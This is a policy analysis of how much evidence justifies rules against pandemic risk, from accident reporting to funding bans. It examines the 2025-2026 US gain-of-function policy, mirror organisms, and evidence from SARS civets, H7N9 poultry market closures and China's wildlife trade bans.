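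If a government sets the standard of proof at the rule's break-even probability, who bears the burden of proof matters much less. At a threshold of 20 percent, requiring the government to show at least a 20 percent chance of danger is almost the same as requiring scientists to show more than an 80 percent chance of safety. The burden still matters when evidence is missing, because the side that bears it then loses by default.

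Governments can also require laboratories to report how many accidents they have had and how well their equipment works, without requiring them to prove that they are safe. Laboratories have this information, and outsiders usually don't. Reporting is most useful when people put the odds at even because they know very little, since even a few years of records could change their estimate.

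## Choosing a rule for laboratories that fits the evidence

A government that wants to prevent a pandemic that starts in a laboratory has options ranging from collecting accident reports to imprisoning scientists. The table lists seven measures, roughly in order of how much they restrict researchers, and the kind of evidence that would plausibly justify each.

| Measure | What it does | Evidence it plausibly needs |
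|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Laboratories disclose accidents and infections | A plausible way for the research to cause harm |
| Biosafety standards | Laboratories meet minimum rules for equipment, training and containment | Records of how accidents happen, and tests showing that the precautions work |
| Independent review | Outsiders judge an experiment before it starts | Signs that some experiments are much riskier than others, and that funders judge their own projects too kindly |
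| Liability or insurance | Laboratories or their funders pay for the harm or insure against it | Risk estimates good enough to set a price, and a way to trace an outbreak |
| Temporary pause | Work stops while somebody answers a question | A credible, serious danger, and a question that somebody can answer in time |
| Funding ban | The government stops paying for a category of research | Good reason to think the danger exceeds the benefit for nearly everything in the category |
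| Criminal ban | Prosecutors can charge anyone who does the research | Stronger evidence of the same kind, and a definition that scientists can apply in advance |

These measures require evidence about current research, and the last two require a lot of it. None of them requires proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

It is fairer to compare a strict measure with the next best weaker one than with no rule at all, which can make the strict measure look better than it is. In the earlier example, dangerous research caused an expected loss of $10 billion per year. Suppose better containment costs $500 million per year and removes 60 percent of the risk. It breaks even when the probability that the research is dangerous is about 8 percent. Suppose a funding ban costs $2.5 billion per year and removes 80 percent. Compared with no rule, the ban breaks even at about 31 percent. Compared with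 containment, it costs an extra $2 billion to prevent an extra $2 billion in losses, so it breaks even only if the research is certain to be dangerous.

### Reports, standards and insurance

American laboratories already report some accidents, but outsiders rarely see the reports. The Intercept (2022) and two researchers, one of them Klotz, obtained more than 5,500 pages on accidents that laboratories had reported to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) over 18 years. Two of those accidents would have been relevant to the debate over gain-of-function research while it was going on, but one came to light 18 months later and the other only in 2021.

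The current NIH guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they mostly leave out natural viruses. Institutions must report the more serious exposures at once and most other significant accidents within 30 days. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research. Under the draft, institutions would report every incident at the two highest biosafety levels, including possible exposures (NIH, 2026).

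This change matters because a laboratory worker can catch a virus that nobody has altered. Many people who suspect a laboratory origin for COVID-19 think this is what happened, and a ban on gain-of-function research would not have prevented it. Even the NIH draft might not cover every such infection. It applies to research in laboratories, so it might not cover an infection caught on a trip to collect bat samples. The unmodified microbes on its list are those that cause disease in people, so it might also exclude a bat virus that had never made anyone ill.

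Some biosafety standards need very little evidence. The 2014 incidents in which CDC staff mistakenly sent out dangerous material are enough to justify testing samples before they leave a high-containment laboratory, because the test is cheap and the mistake has already happened. A rule requiring every laboratory to rebuild its ventilation would need much better data on how infections occur.

Liability is harder to apply to pandemics, because a pandemic does more damage than any laboratory could pay for, and victims may never be able to show where the virus came from. In 2017 Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed including the expected harm of risky research in its cost, for example through compulsory insurance. The premium would depend on whose risk estimate the insurer believed. A laboratory would owe at least $1.7 billion a year by Lipsitch and Inglesby's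 estimate, if each life were valued at $1 million, and $16 million by Klotz's calculation from the Gryphon draft. It would owe about $3,000 at most by Fouchier's estimate, assuming a pandemic killed 100 million people. No insurer could set a fair price from these figures, but the hope of a lower premium would give laboratories a strong reason to measure how well their precautions work.

A criminal ban can work when the forbidden act is easy to recognize. Since 2004, it has been a crime in the United States to possess the smallpox virus without government authorization, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The virus is deadly, it no longer exists in nature, and hardly any laboratory has a reason to keep it. Scientists don't need to estimate probabilities to know whether they are breaking the law.

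### Asilomar

When a rule fits its evidence badly, the signs often appear within a few years. Researchers can't tell what it covers, low-risk work stops, promised reviews rarely happen, or nobody has set a date for revising it. The best-known early attempt to control risky biology avoided most of these problems.

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread among people. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under strict conditions. Riskier experiments needed better containment, and some also needed weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.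 The scientists still postponed a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

NIH turned these recommendations into its guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years. By then scientists had tested some of the original fears. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it did not settle in their guts. Researchers in a maximum-containment laboratory exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus, and the mice almost never became infected. By the early 1980s NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments from the strict rules.

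When Berg's group asked for the pause, nobody had been harmed and nobody could estimate the risk. The evidence of danger was weaker than it is today for respiratory viruses, which have escaped from laboratories and killed people. The pause was still reasonable, since it lasted only about seven months and covered a short list of experiments. But the strict rules that followed slowed research on tumor viruses, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regret the whole episode.

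But Asilomar is an imperfect model for virology. Researchers could safely test whether weakened bacteria survived in people, but they can't infect volunteers with an altered bird flu to find out whether it spreads, so rules on such viruses will probably have to stay in place longer without a decisive test.

### Lists, pauses and reviews

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research in March 2012, during the dispute over the ferret experiments. As FAS (2012) described it, officials would start with a plan to reduce the risk. They could classify the research or stop funding it only if milder measures were inadequate. This is a good design for a rule because the restriction depends on what the reviewers find.

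Flu researchers ended their voluntary halt to H5N1 experiments in January 2013. The following month, the U.S. government published new requirements for funding work on H5N1 and 14 other agents. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) called the requirements a direct response to the controversy. The halt therefore achieved something, though it lasted much longer than planned and some advocates of tougher oversight were still dissatisfied. In September 2014, a second set of rules required federally funded scientists who worked with any of 15 pathogens and toxins to alert their institutions to possible dual-use concerns, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

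With a list, scientists know exactly when a rule applies to them, but the list can leave out the next threat. The list of 15 contained no coronavirus, even though SARS had escaped from laboratories ten years earlier.

The funding pause that began in October 2014 covered coronaviruses. Its main faults were that it was too broad, covering Baric's work on MERS in mice, and that it had no fixed end date. Scientists told Undark that the changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of flu and coronaviruses before COVID-19 (*The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, 2024).

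From December 2017, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. Klotz and Koblentz thought the principles for weighing risks and benefits were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. According to Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged.

The handful of reviews might mean that very dangerous proposals are rare, or that they never reached the panel, which saw only the projects that funding agencies sent to it. The rules applied to pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. NIH explained in 2021 that it had not referred a grant for bat coronavirus research in Wuhan because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people. That was a defensible reading of the rule, but it left the decision about outside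 review to the agency paying for the work. Some scientists told Zimmer and Gorman (2021) that enforcement was far from transparent, so outsiders could not check other such decisions either. Other scientists found the policy overly restrictive.

The Biden administration tried to fix these problems in May 2024. Its policy covered more experiments than the old one but fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he gave it an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research. Agencies would also still have decided which of their own projects needed the toughest scrutiny.

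On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to replace the policy, so nobody found out how well it would have worked.

### The 2025 suspensions

Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to its *Implementation Update*, NIH also planned to suspend existing projects of this kind and told grant holders to identify any in their own laboratories.

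The projects it suspended were a strange selection if the aim was to prevent a pandemic. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Sara Reardon's July 2026 report for Science, reports that forty projects remained suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists don't usually consider tuberculosis likely to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not work directly with the viruses.

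An escaped strain of drug-resistant tuberculosis could kill people, so some of these experiments may deserve strict containment. But tuberculosis already kills more than a million people each year. If the suspensions caused a one-year delay in an advance that would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, more than 10,000 people would die. An official would need strong evidence of danger to justify that delay, and tuberculosis spreads slowly, which is evidence against a sudden pandemic.

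The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took more than 14 months. The temporary suspensions continued in the meantime, so they lasted much longer than planned, as in 2012 and 2014.

### How the July 2026 policy defines danger

The new U.S. Government policy carries the date July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, or DGOF. An experiment falls into this category if it meets two conditions. The first is that it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

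1. making the harm from a biological agent worse;
2. disrupting useful immunity or making a vaccine less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent.

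The second condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences." The policy's examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm product.

The seven outcomes do not separate useful experiments from dangerous ones very well. The table applies both conditions to several experiments.

| Experiment | Outcomes it seems to meet | What the second condition depends on |
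|---|---|---|
| Making bird flu spread between ferrets | 4 and 5 | Whether the virus could also spread between people |
| Adapting MERS to mice | 5 | How well the adapted virus still infects people |
| Making flu resistant to a new drug in order to test the drug | 3 | Whether the strain spreads well and other drugs still work |
| Rebuilding the 1918 flu virus | 7 | How much protection people have from later strains |
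| Making insulin in bacteria | none | does not apply |

Most of the decision therefore depends on the phrase "could result in," for which the policy sets no probability. Under a footnote, officials should also weigh the potential benefits for vaccines, drugs and similar products against the potential harm. This could allow the MERS experiments, but the footnote does not specify how large a benefit has to be.

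The policy also sets a low bar for the size of the harm. In the earlier example, a $1 billion rule that halved the risk of a $10 trillion pandemic was worth its cost if that risk was above 0.02 percent per year. If the rule instead halved the risk of a $10 billion trade loss, the risk would have to be above 20 percent per year. The policy's definition covers both kinds of harm, even though a risk high enough to justify banning the most dangerous flu experiments may be a thousand times too low to justify banning an experiment that threatens only a crop.

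Earlier rules on dual-use research relied on a list of pathogens that left out coronaviruses. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a move to an approach based on the potential consequences of the research. This closes that gap, but scientists are now less able to tell in advance whether a rule applies to them.

### The line between banned and reviewable research

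Research counts as "potential DGOF" if it could produce one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. The government may fund it only after independent reviewers check that it does not meet the definition of DGOF.

The difference is how likely the outcome is. An experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is ineligible for funding. An experiment has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood," which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no numbers for either phrase. Suppose an experiment has a 10 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible. A reviewer who thinks a substantial risk starts at 5 percent would have to reject it, while one who thinks it starts at 20 percent could approve it. The American Society for Microbiology called the distinction ambiguous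 in its response to the policy (ASM 2026).

Researchers must also submit a risk mitigation plan for any potential DGOF project. But under the policy's definition, the plan must not be a way to allow DGOF research, or even potential DGOF research. Read literally, the policy requires scientists to write a plan for a project that the plan cannot allow. The drafters probably meant that scientists should change the experiment until it no longer carries the risk, but a scientist who faces penalties for a wrong answer would want the policy to state this explicitly.

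### The review body and the penalties

A single body will review potential DGOF projects for all federal agencies. Its members will include biologists, doctors, ethicists, safety specialists and law enforcement officials, and the government will have to publish their names. The body will report each year on its recommendations, omitting sensitive information. In an emergency, or when a project is critical to national security, agencies can ask for a review within 30 days.

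This improves on the 2017 panel. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work. They will still have some influence, because they set up the body and make the final decision after its recommendation. The body will also depend on scientists, universities and agencies to identify risky proposals. To catch proposals they miss, it may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists deny that their work raises any concern. Such audits could show whether the 2017 panel saw few projects because few were risky or because people didn't send it the risky ones.

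The body should normally finish a review within 90 days, but the policy sets no consequence for taking longer. Scientists cannot begin a project until the reviewers respond, so a late review holds up their work. In effect, this puts the burden of proof on the scientists even when they have supplied all the evidence the reviewers need.

Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. A university can face these penalties for a violation by one of its scientists. Grant terms will also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who lied to get public money. The policy does not compensate people infected by an escaped pathogen.

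A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of DGOF must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule is sensible, but the policy also penalizes "failure to recognize" such research, and Gronvall pointed out to Reardon that scientists often do an experiment because they can't predict the result.

The penalties could easily discourage useful work. Suppose a university receives $500 million per year in federal life sciences funding. Losing that for five years would cost $2.5 billion, so even a 1 in 1,000 chance of the full penalty has an expected cost of $2.5 million. A cautious university might refuse to host a $2.5 million project for that reason alone. Lower penalties for honest mistakes would reduce this problem without protecting people who lie.

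### Mirror organisms

The policy bars funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which don't yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins are built almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make mirror cells, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that control natural bacteria might be unable to attack it too. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group thought making one was probably at least a decade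 away.

Mirror organisms have no accident record, so nobody can calculate a risk per laboratory-year. The case for a ban rests instead on a mechanism that scientists can examine and a harm that might be impossible to reverse. A ban would also require scientists to give up little, since nobody would have to abandon a working mirror organism. They could still study individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes struggle to break them down. Reardon reported that some scientists think a ban would be premature. Their objection would be stronger if mirror organisms had clear benefits that mirror molecules lacked. The government also loses little by acting early, because it can revise the ban if later research shows that immune systems would cope with mirror organisms.

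This ban can be justified at far less than even odds, but it would be a poor precedent for banning an established field, where much more would be lost.

### Computational research and private money

The policy exempts purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes making the agent. The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine biology and artificial intelligence. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous projects.

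This exemption makes sense for accidents, because a computer file can't infect the person who wrote it. It makes less sense for misuse, since a design could help someone else make the agent. The policy counts information hazards as a possible serious consequence, so the monitoring group will have to consider whether some designs are dangerous even before anyone builds them.

Private funding leaves a larger gap. Universities that receive federal life sciences money must look for DGOF research in all their laboratories, including privately funded ones, and report it once a year, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. An institution without federal funding doesn't have to report it, though ignoring the policy may affect its chances of getting federal money later. Separate federal regulations on select agents still restrict a private company's experiments with the most tightly controlled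 pathogens, but the company could experiment with a less closely regulated virus.

A footnote in the policy states that stopping all DGOF research would take further legislation. Congress had not passed a general ban on such research by the time the policy came out. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the Risky Research Review Act in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would create an independent board with the power to block federal funding for high-risk research. That would strengthen the reviews, but it would not cover privately funded work either.

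A related policy has the same gap. It will require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the government's screening rules, but it does not cover other buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can extend the requirement to them with legislative text that already exists. Screening is much easier to regulate by law than DGOF, because a supplier can check an order against known dangerous sequences without deciding whether an experiment "could" harm society.

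### The reaction

Few of the experts who criticized the policy opposed oversight itself. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter controls, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive." His criticism is serious because it means the text leaves open whether the most dangerous experiments will stop and whether harmless ones will continue.

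Gronvall thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. The tuberculosis and antibody suspensions are evidence of such an effect, but they don't show that anyone intended it, because careless drafting and nervous officials could produce the same result.

The American Society for Microbiology supported robust oversight but warned that broad definitions and high penalties would leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, was more positive about the international rules, calling them a step toward holding the rest of the world to American standards. The rules require agencies to check that foreign laboratories meet American safety requirements. This partly addresses the worry that strict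 rules at home push dangerous work abroad, but only for work that American taxpayers fund.

### What agencies still have to decide

Many of these problems depend on guidance from the agencies. The policy gives them 90 days to set up the review body, until October 18, 2026, counting from the policy's date, or October 26, counting from its release. They have 120 days, until the second half of November, to publish lists of foreign entities of concern and issue guidance to universities. Another passage in the policy gives agencies 180 days, until January 2027, to issue their guidance. The two guidance deadlines may refer to different documents, but the policy does not clearly distinguish them.

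It is unclear whether agencies met the deadlines that have passed. In September, biosafety specialists David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz were still collecting suggestions for what the guidance should contain, according to Pandora Report (2026). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* lists the DNA screening guidance that NIH issued on November 13 among recent policy changes. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set no date for a decision on the suspended projects, which stay paused until NIH has its own requirements in place.

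The guidance could make the policy fit the evidence much better without changing the ban. Agencies could publish worked examples and state that the ban doesn't cover routine vaccine strains, antibody studies and most tuberculosis research. They could reserve the funding ban for experiments likely to create a virus that spreads easily and causes severe disease in people, especially when a safer study would answer a similar question. The ferret experiments come close to that description, and reviewers have found few clear benefits from them. Research with a less certain risk could go to the review body, which would have to decide by a firm deadline and publish its reasons.

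The White House must review the policy at least every four years, which is better than the open-ended pause of 2014. But the policy does not require agencies to collect the figures that would make a review useful, such as how many laboratory workers become infected, how many risky proposals the audits find, and how long harmless projects are delayed. If agencies start collecting these figures now, the reviewers in 2030 will have data that people lacked when they debated the ferret experiments.

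## The same test applied to live animal markets

Senator Romney wanted to protect people from markets as well as laboratories, so the low-bar objection should apply equally to both. For each, a government needs to know how dangerous the activity is, how well a rule would work and what it would cost. Much of the evidence on markets comes from two outbreaks years before COVID-19.

### How a market passes on a virus

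At a market, animals that would never meet in the wild sit in neighboring cages. A virus can spread between species there, and each new host gives it more chances to acquire mutations that help it infect people. Traders, butchers and customers are also close to the animals all day, so an infection that is very unlikely from any one contact can become likely over a year. If each contact has a 1 in 100,000 chance of infecting someone and a market has 1,000 contacts a day, someone will catch the virus about every 100 days.

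*Antibodies to SARS Coronavirus in Civets* (Tu, Crameri and colleagues, 2004) compared market and farm animals during a cull in southern China's Guangdong province. At a market in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, 14 of 18 civets had antibodies to the SARS virus, a sign of past infection. Only 4 of 38 civets from farms in the province had them, and all four lived on one farm that had bought most of its animals from markets. Traders kept several species close together, and because civets were expensive, a batch might wait in a storehouse for weeks. The sample was small and not random, but the large difference suggests that most of the infected civets caught the virus while traders were moving and selling them. A rule on markets might therefore remove much of the risk without closing every farm.

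In *Wildlife trade drives animal-to-human pathogen transmission over 40 years*, Gippet, Carlson and colleagues (2026) found that 41 percent of traded mammal species worldwide share at least one pathogen with people, compared with 6.4 percent of other mammal species. Part of this gap exists because scientists study traded animals more closely. After adjusting for this and other differences, traded species were about 1.5 times as likely to share a pathogen with people, and selling a species alive added to the risk. The data don't show whether each pathogen passed from animals to people or from people to animals. Gippet and colleagues warn that rules aimed at only one part of the trade are unlikely to prevent outbreaks.

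### SARS and the 2003 ban

SARS appeared in Guangdong in November 2002, and many of the first patients handled food or animals for a living. Xu and colleagues' *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China* reports that 13 percent of live-animal traders in Guangzhou had antibodies to the virus, compared with 1.2 percent of a healthy control group. Among those who mainly traded civets, the figure was 72.7 percent.

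China banned the wildlife trade in late April 2003. Peter Li's *Reopening the Trade after SARS* describes what followed. In May, scientists from Hong Kong and Shenzhen announced they had found the SARS virus in civets and two other species from Guangdong markets. In June, a team from an agricultural university in Beijing announced it had found none in 732 samples from seven regions. On August 5, the forestry authorities let people farm, sell and eat 54 species again, including civets. Klaus Stöhr, a virologist at the World Health Organization (WHO), had appealed to the "cautionary principle" and said that one "would certainly think twice" before letting such an animal back into the markets (WORLD's *Let them eat cats*).

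The government dropped the rule when studies conflicted, but that conflict may not have been the main reason. Peter Li argues that the reversal was almost certain because officials saw wildlife farming as a way to reduce rural poverty and the industry was lobbying to reopen.

Four people in Guangzhou fell ill with SARS that winter. *SARS-CoV Infection in a Restaurant from Palm Civet* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2005) traces two of the cases to a restaurant that kept six live civets in cages by its front door. The restaurant had reportedly bought them at a Guangzhou market, and all six carried the virus. One patient was a waitress who often passed the cages, and the other was a doctor who had eaten within five meters of them. The part of the virus's genome that the researchers could read was identical in both patients and four of the civets.

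All four patients recovered, and none of their 257 contacts became infected. Lifting the ban therefore did little harm, but officials could not have known in August that the virus would return in a milder form. In January 2004 they ordered the destruction of animals that might carry it.

Civets may not be the whole explanation. *Review of Bats and SARS* notes that at least one patient that winter had no contact with them, and that none of the traders surveyed during the first outbreak had shown symptoms. The antibodies suggest that many traders had caught a mild form of the virus. If other species also carried it, that weakens the case against civets but not the case for controlling markets that sell many species together.

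### Closing poultry markets

In March 2013, the H7N9 strain of bird flu began to infect people in eastern China. It caused little illness in poultry, so traders had no warning. By June 2017 it had infected 1,507 people in mainland China, and about 40 percent of confirmed patients died. Most of those infected had probably caught it from live birds, and it never spread easily between people.

In April 2013, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Huzhou and Nanjing closed their live poultry markets as a precaution. Yu and colleagues (2014) studied the closures in *Effect of closure of live poultry markets on poultry-to-person transmission*. Their main analysis used 60 of the 85 laboratory-confirmed cases in the four cities up to June 7. Their model assumed one constant risk of infection before the closures and another afterwards, and allowed for the few days between infection and illness. They estimated that closing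 the markets reduced daily infections by 99 percent in Shanghai and Hangzhou and by 97 percent in Huzhou and Nanjing. The estimate for Huzhou was the least certain, with a range of 68 to 100 percent.

The model had no comparison city where the markets stayed open. H7N9 also became rare in the summer, so some of the decline in cases might have happened anyway. Two other findings make the season less likely to be the main explanation. *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology* tracked patients with unexplained pneumonia in three of the cities. Thirty-one tested positive in the week before the closures, eight in the week after and two in the week after that, a very fast drop for a change of season. When the virus returned the next winter, *Poultry Market Closures and Human Infection with Influenza A(H7N9) Virus, China, 2013–14* found that closures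 were again highly effective in the worst-affected cities of two provinces.

This is much better evidence than anyone has for a laboratory rule. Chinese cities closed their markets and counted the infections, whereas Fouchier had to assume how well quarantine works.

The closures were expensive, however. Medical Xpress (2013) reported estimated losses of more than 57 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. That is far too much to pay to prevent a few hundred infections, so the economic case depends on the chance that H7N9 would have evolved to spread between people. Assuming a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the closures were worth their cost if they lowered that chance by at least 1 in 1,250, but nobody knows whether they did. Some of the losses would have happened anyway, because shoppers were already afraid to buy chicken.

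Measures cheaper than full closure work less well. *Effect of Live Poultry Market Closure on Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Activity* (Yuan, Lau and colleagues, 2015) reports that regular cleaning and monthly rest days, when markets hold no live birds, reduced detections of bird flu viruses other than H7N9 in Guangzhou's retail markets by 34 percent. A city could use these measures all year and keep full closures for outbreaks.

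### Where the birds went

Farmers still had chickens to sell when the markets closed. *Closure of live bird markets leads to the spread of H7N9 influenza* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tracks shipments from a trading company in Anhui province. The company sent birds to 44 counties in March 2013 and to 69 in April, as cities closed their markets.

The following winter, Guangdong began closing markets in late December. From January 16 to 23, three wholesale markets in neighboring Hunan received an average of 21,602 birds a day from Guangdong and Guangxi, compared with 5,716 at other times. A cluster of human cases appeared in Hunan a week or two after shipments from the infected provinces increased. Between the first and second waves, the share of patients who were farmers rose from 21 to 31 percent, perhaps because the virus had reached smaller towns where markets were run less carefully.

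The study's title overstates the evidence. Prices and news coverage changed at the same time as the closures, and the January surge came just before the Lunar New Year, when families buy more chicken. But the explanation is plausible, and it matters for the break-even calculation. Suppose a city's markets would infect 100 people and closing them prevents 97 infections. If a third of the birds then go to markets twice as dangerous, they infect about 67 people elsewhere, and the closure prevents only about 30 infections overall. Restricting shipments out of infected areas would preserve more of the benefit.

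Li and colleagues note that illegal selling often follows market closures, partly because many people in southern and eastern China prefer freshly killed chicken and distrust chilled meat.

### The 2020 ban and its exemptions

Wuhan's markets sold more than 47,000 wild animals of 38 species between May 2017 and November 2019, according to *Animal sales from Wuhan wet markets immediately prior to the COVID-19 pandemic*. Thirty-one of those species were legally protected, so China already had rules that officials weren't enforcing.

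China closed the Huanan market on January 1, 2020, suspended the wildlife trade later that month, and on February 24 permanently banned eating wild land animals and trading them for food. The ban does not cover fur, traditional medicine or pets. ActAsia's *Q&A*, published by an animal welfare group, explains that Chinese law treats animals bred for fur as livestock. These include raccoon dogs, one of the species scientists suspect of passing on COVID-19. Farms can therefore keep them in large numbers, and someone may illegally sell the meat.

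The ban seems to have had some effect at first. *Taxonomic Composition, Trade Networks, and Consumer Demand in China's Illegal Bird Trade* reports that court verdicts for illegal bird trading fell sharply in 2020 and 2021, and that surveys of 12 bird markets found a smaller proportion of wild birds. But verdicts are a poor measure of the trade because they also fall when the police bring fewer cases. The pandemic may also have reduced the trade by disrupting commerce generally.

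The most recent evaluation, *China's Wildlife Regulations After COVID-19* (Otsuka, 2026), is less encouraging and concludes that enforcement of the trade ban effectively ended in June 2022. A revised Wildlife Protection Law took effect in May 2023. It prohibits eating many wild animals but relaxed the rules on breeding them, so some farmers who once needed a permit now only have to notify the authorities. Otsuka worries that animals raised for medicine will end up as food.

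The dispute over COVID-19's origin may have weakened the rules too. As American pressure over the pandemic grew, Chinese diplomats began to deny that the virus had come from China, and calls within the country for strict wildlife controls faded. Otsuka thinks this influenced the new law. Advocates who had cited SARS to justify the controls would have had an argument that didn't depend on what happened in Wuhan.

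In April 2021, WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the UN Environment Programme issued joint guidance, *Reducing Public Health Risks associated with the Sale of Live Wild Animals*, which called on governments to suspend the trade in wild-caught live mammals for food or breeding and to close the parts of markets that sold them. Food Safety News' *WHO appeals for pause on sale of live wild animals in markets* (2021) reports an exception for countries with effective regulation and proper risk assessments. The guidance has the narrow scope that critics of the laboratory rules have asked for, because it does not restrict sales of fish, vegetables or most meat. But the suspension covers only animals caught in the wild, and *Review of Bats and SARS* notes that most or all of the civets in Chinese markets came from farms.

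The guidance isn't binding, and no international body has the job of preventing market outbreaks. *Preventing zoonotic spillover through regulatory frameworks governing wildlife trade*, a 2025 review, found that responsibility for the trade is fragmented. The main treaty, CITES, is meant to stop international trade from driving species to extinction, so it may not cover a common animal that carries dangerous viruses.

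### What prevention would cost

Strict rules on wild mammals and on poultry affect different people. Traditional markets supply much of the affordable fresh food in poorer countries, so closing all of them would hurt many families. In Guangdong, wild mammals were often a luxury. Peter Li reports that steamed pangolin for four could cost more than 5,000 yuan. A ban there takes little food from the poor, though farmers and traders lose income. Elsewhere, some rural communities depend on wild meat, and *Trading Tactics*, which favors strict limits, acknowledges critics who call broad trade bans naïve or neo-colonial.

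Governments can reduce both the hardship and the temptation to sell illegally by paying people to leave the trade. HSI Australia's *Wuhan, China bans eating of wildlife in response to COVID-19* lists compensation of 600 yuan per civet for Chinese farmers.

The best-known estimate of the total cost comes from Dobson and colleagues' *Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention* (2020), which has an upper figure of $31.2 billion a year. According to Science News' *To prevent the next pandemic* (2020), ending China's wild meat trade accounts for $19.4 billion of this, and most of the rest would pay to halve deforestation. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Solutions for preventing the next pandemic* gives a lower figure of $22 billion a year and puts this at 2 percent of the cost of COVID-19, which it estimates at $10 trillion to $20 trillion. One year's spending is about 0.1 to 0.2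 percent of that cost, so the 2 percent figure makes sense only for a decade or more of spending.

Measures that cost little compared with a pandemic may still not be worthwhile, because they might prevent very little. *Infection threat shapes our social instincts* reports that Dobson's package would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a pandemic in the next year by about a quarter. For example, if that chance is 1 percent and a pandemic costs $11.5 trillion, reducing the chance by a quarter is worth about $29 billion. The package's effect on the chance of a pandemic is much less certain than its cost.

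The $19.4 billion figure for ending the wild meat trade is close to the industry's entire annual revenue. Ending the trade would cost society less than that, because farmers can raise other animals and customers can eat something else. Dobson and colleagues also say the industry employs some 15 million people, but Otsuka gives a similar number for all of China's wildlife industries, including fur and medicine. A ban on wild meat would probably put far fewer people than that out of work.

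Even at $19.4 billion a year, the ban would pay for itself if it prevented one $10 trillion pandemic about every 500 years. The industry began to grow in the 1980s, so someone who gives even odds that COVID-19 came from a market can attribute half a pandemic to the industry over about 40 years, or one every 80 years. At a 10 percent chance of a market origin, the rate is one every 400 years. These rates are crude and probably too high, since nobody would be doing the calculation if COVID-19 hadn't happened. The comparison also assumes that the ban works, and the Chinese ban seems to have worked only for a while.

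*The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (Bernstein, Ando and colleagues, 2022) finds that monitoring viruses, managing the wildlife trade and slowing deforestation would cost less than a twentieth of the value of the lives lost each year to new animal viruses. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* argues that the estimated toll, an average of 3.3 million deaths a year, depends mainly on the 1918 influenza, which increases it almost tenfold. The next largest contributor is HIV, which spread for decades before doctors recognized it.

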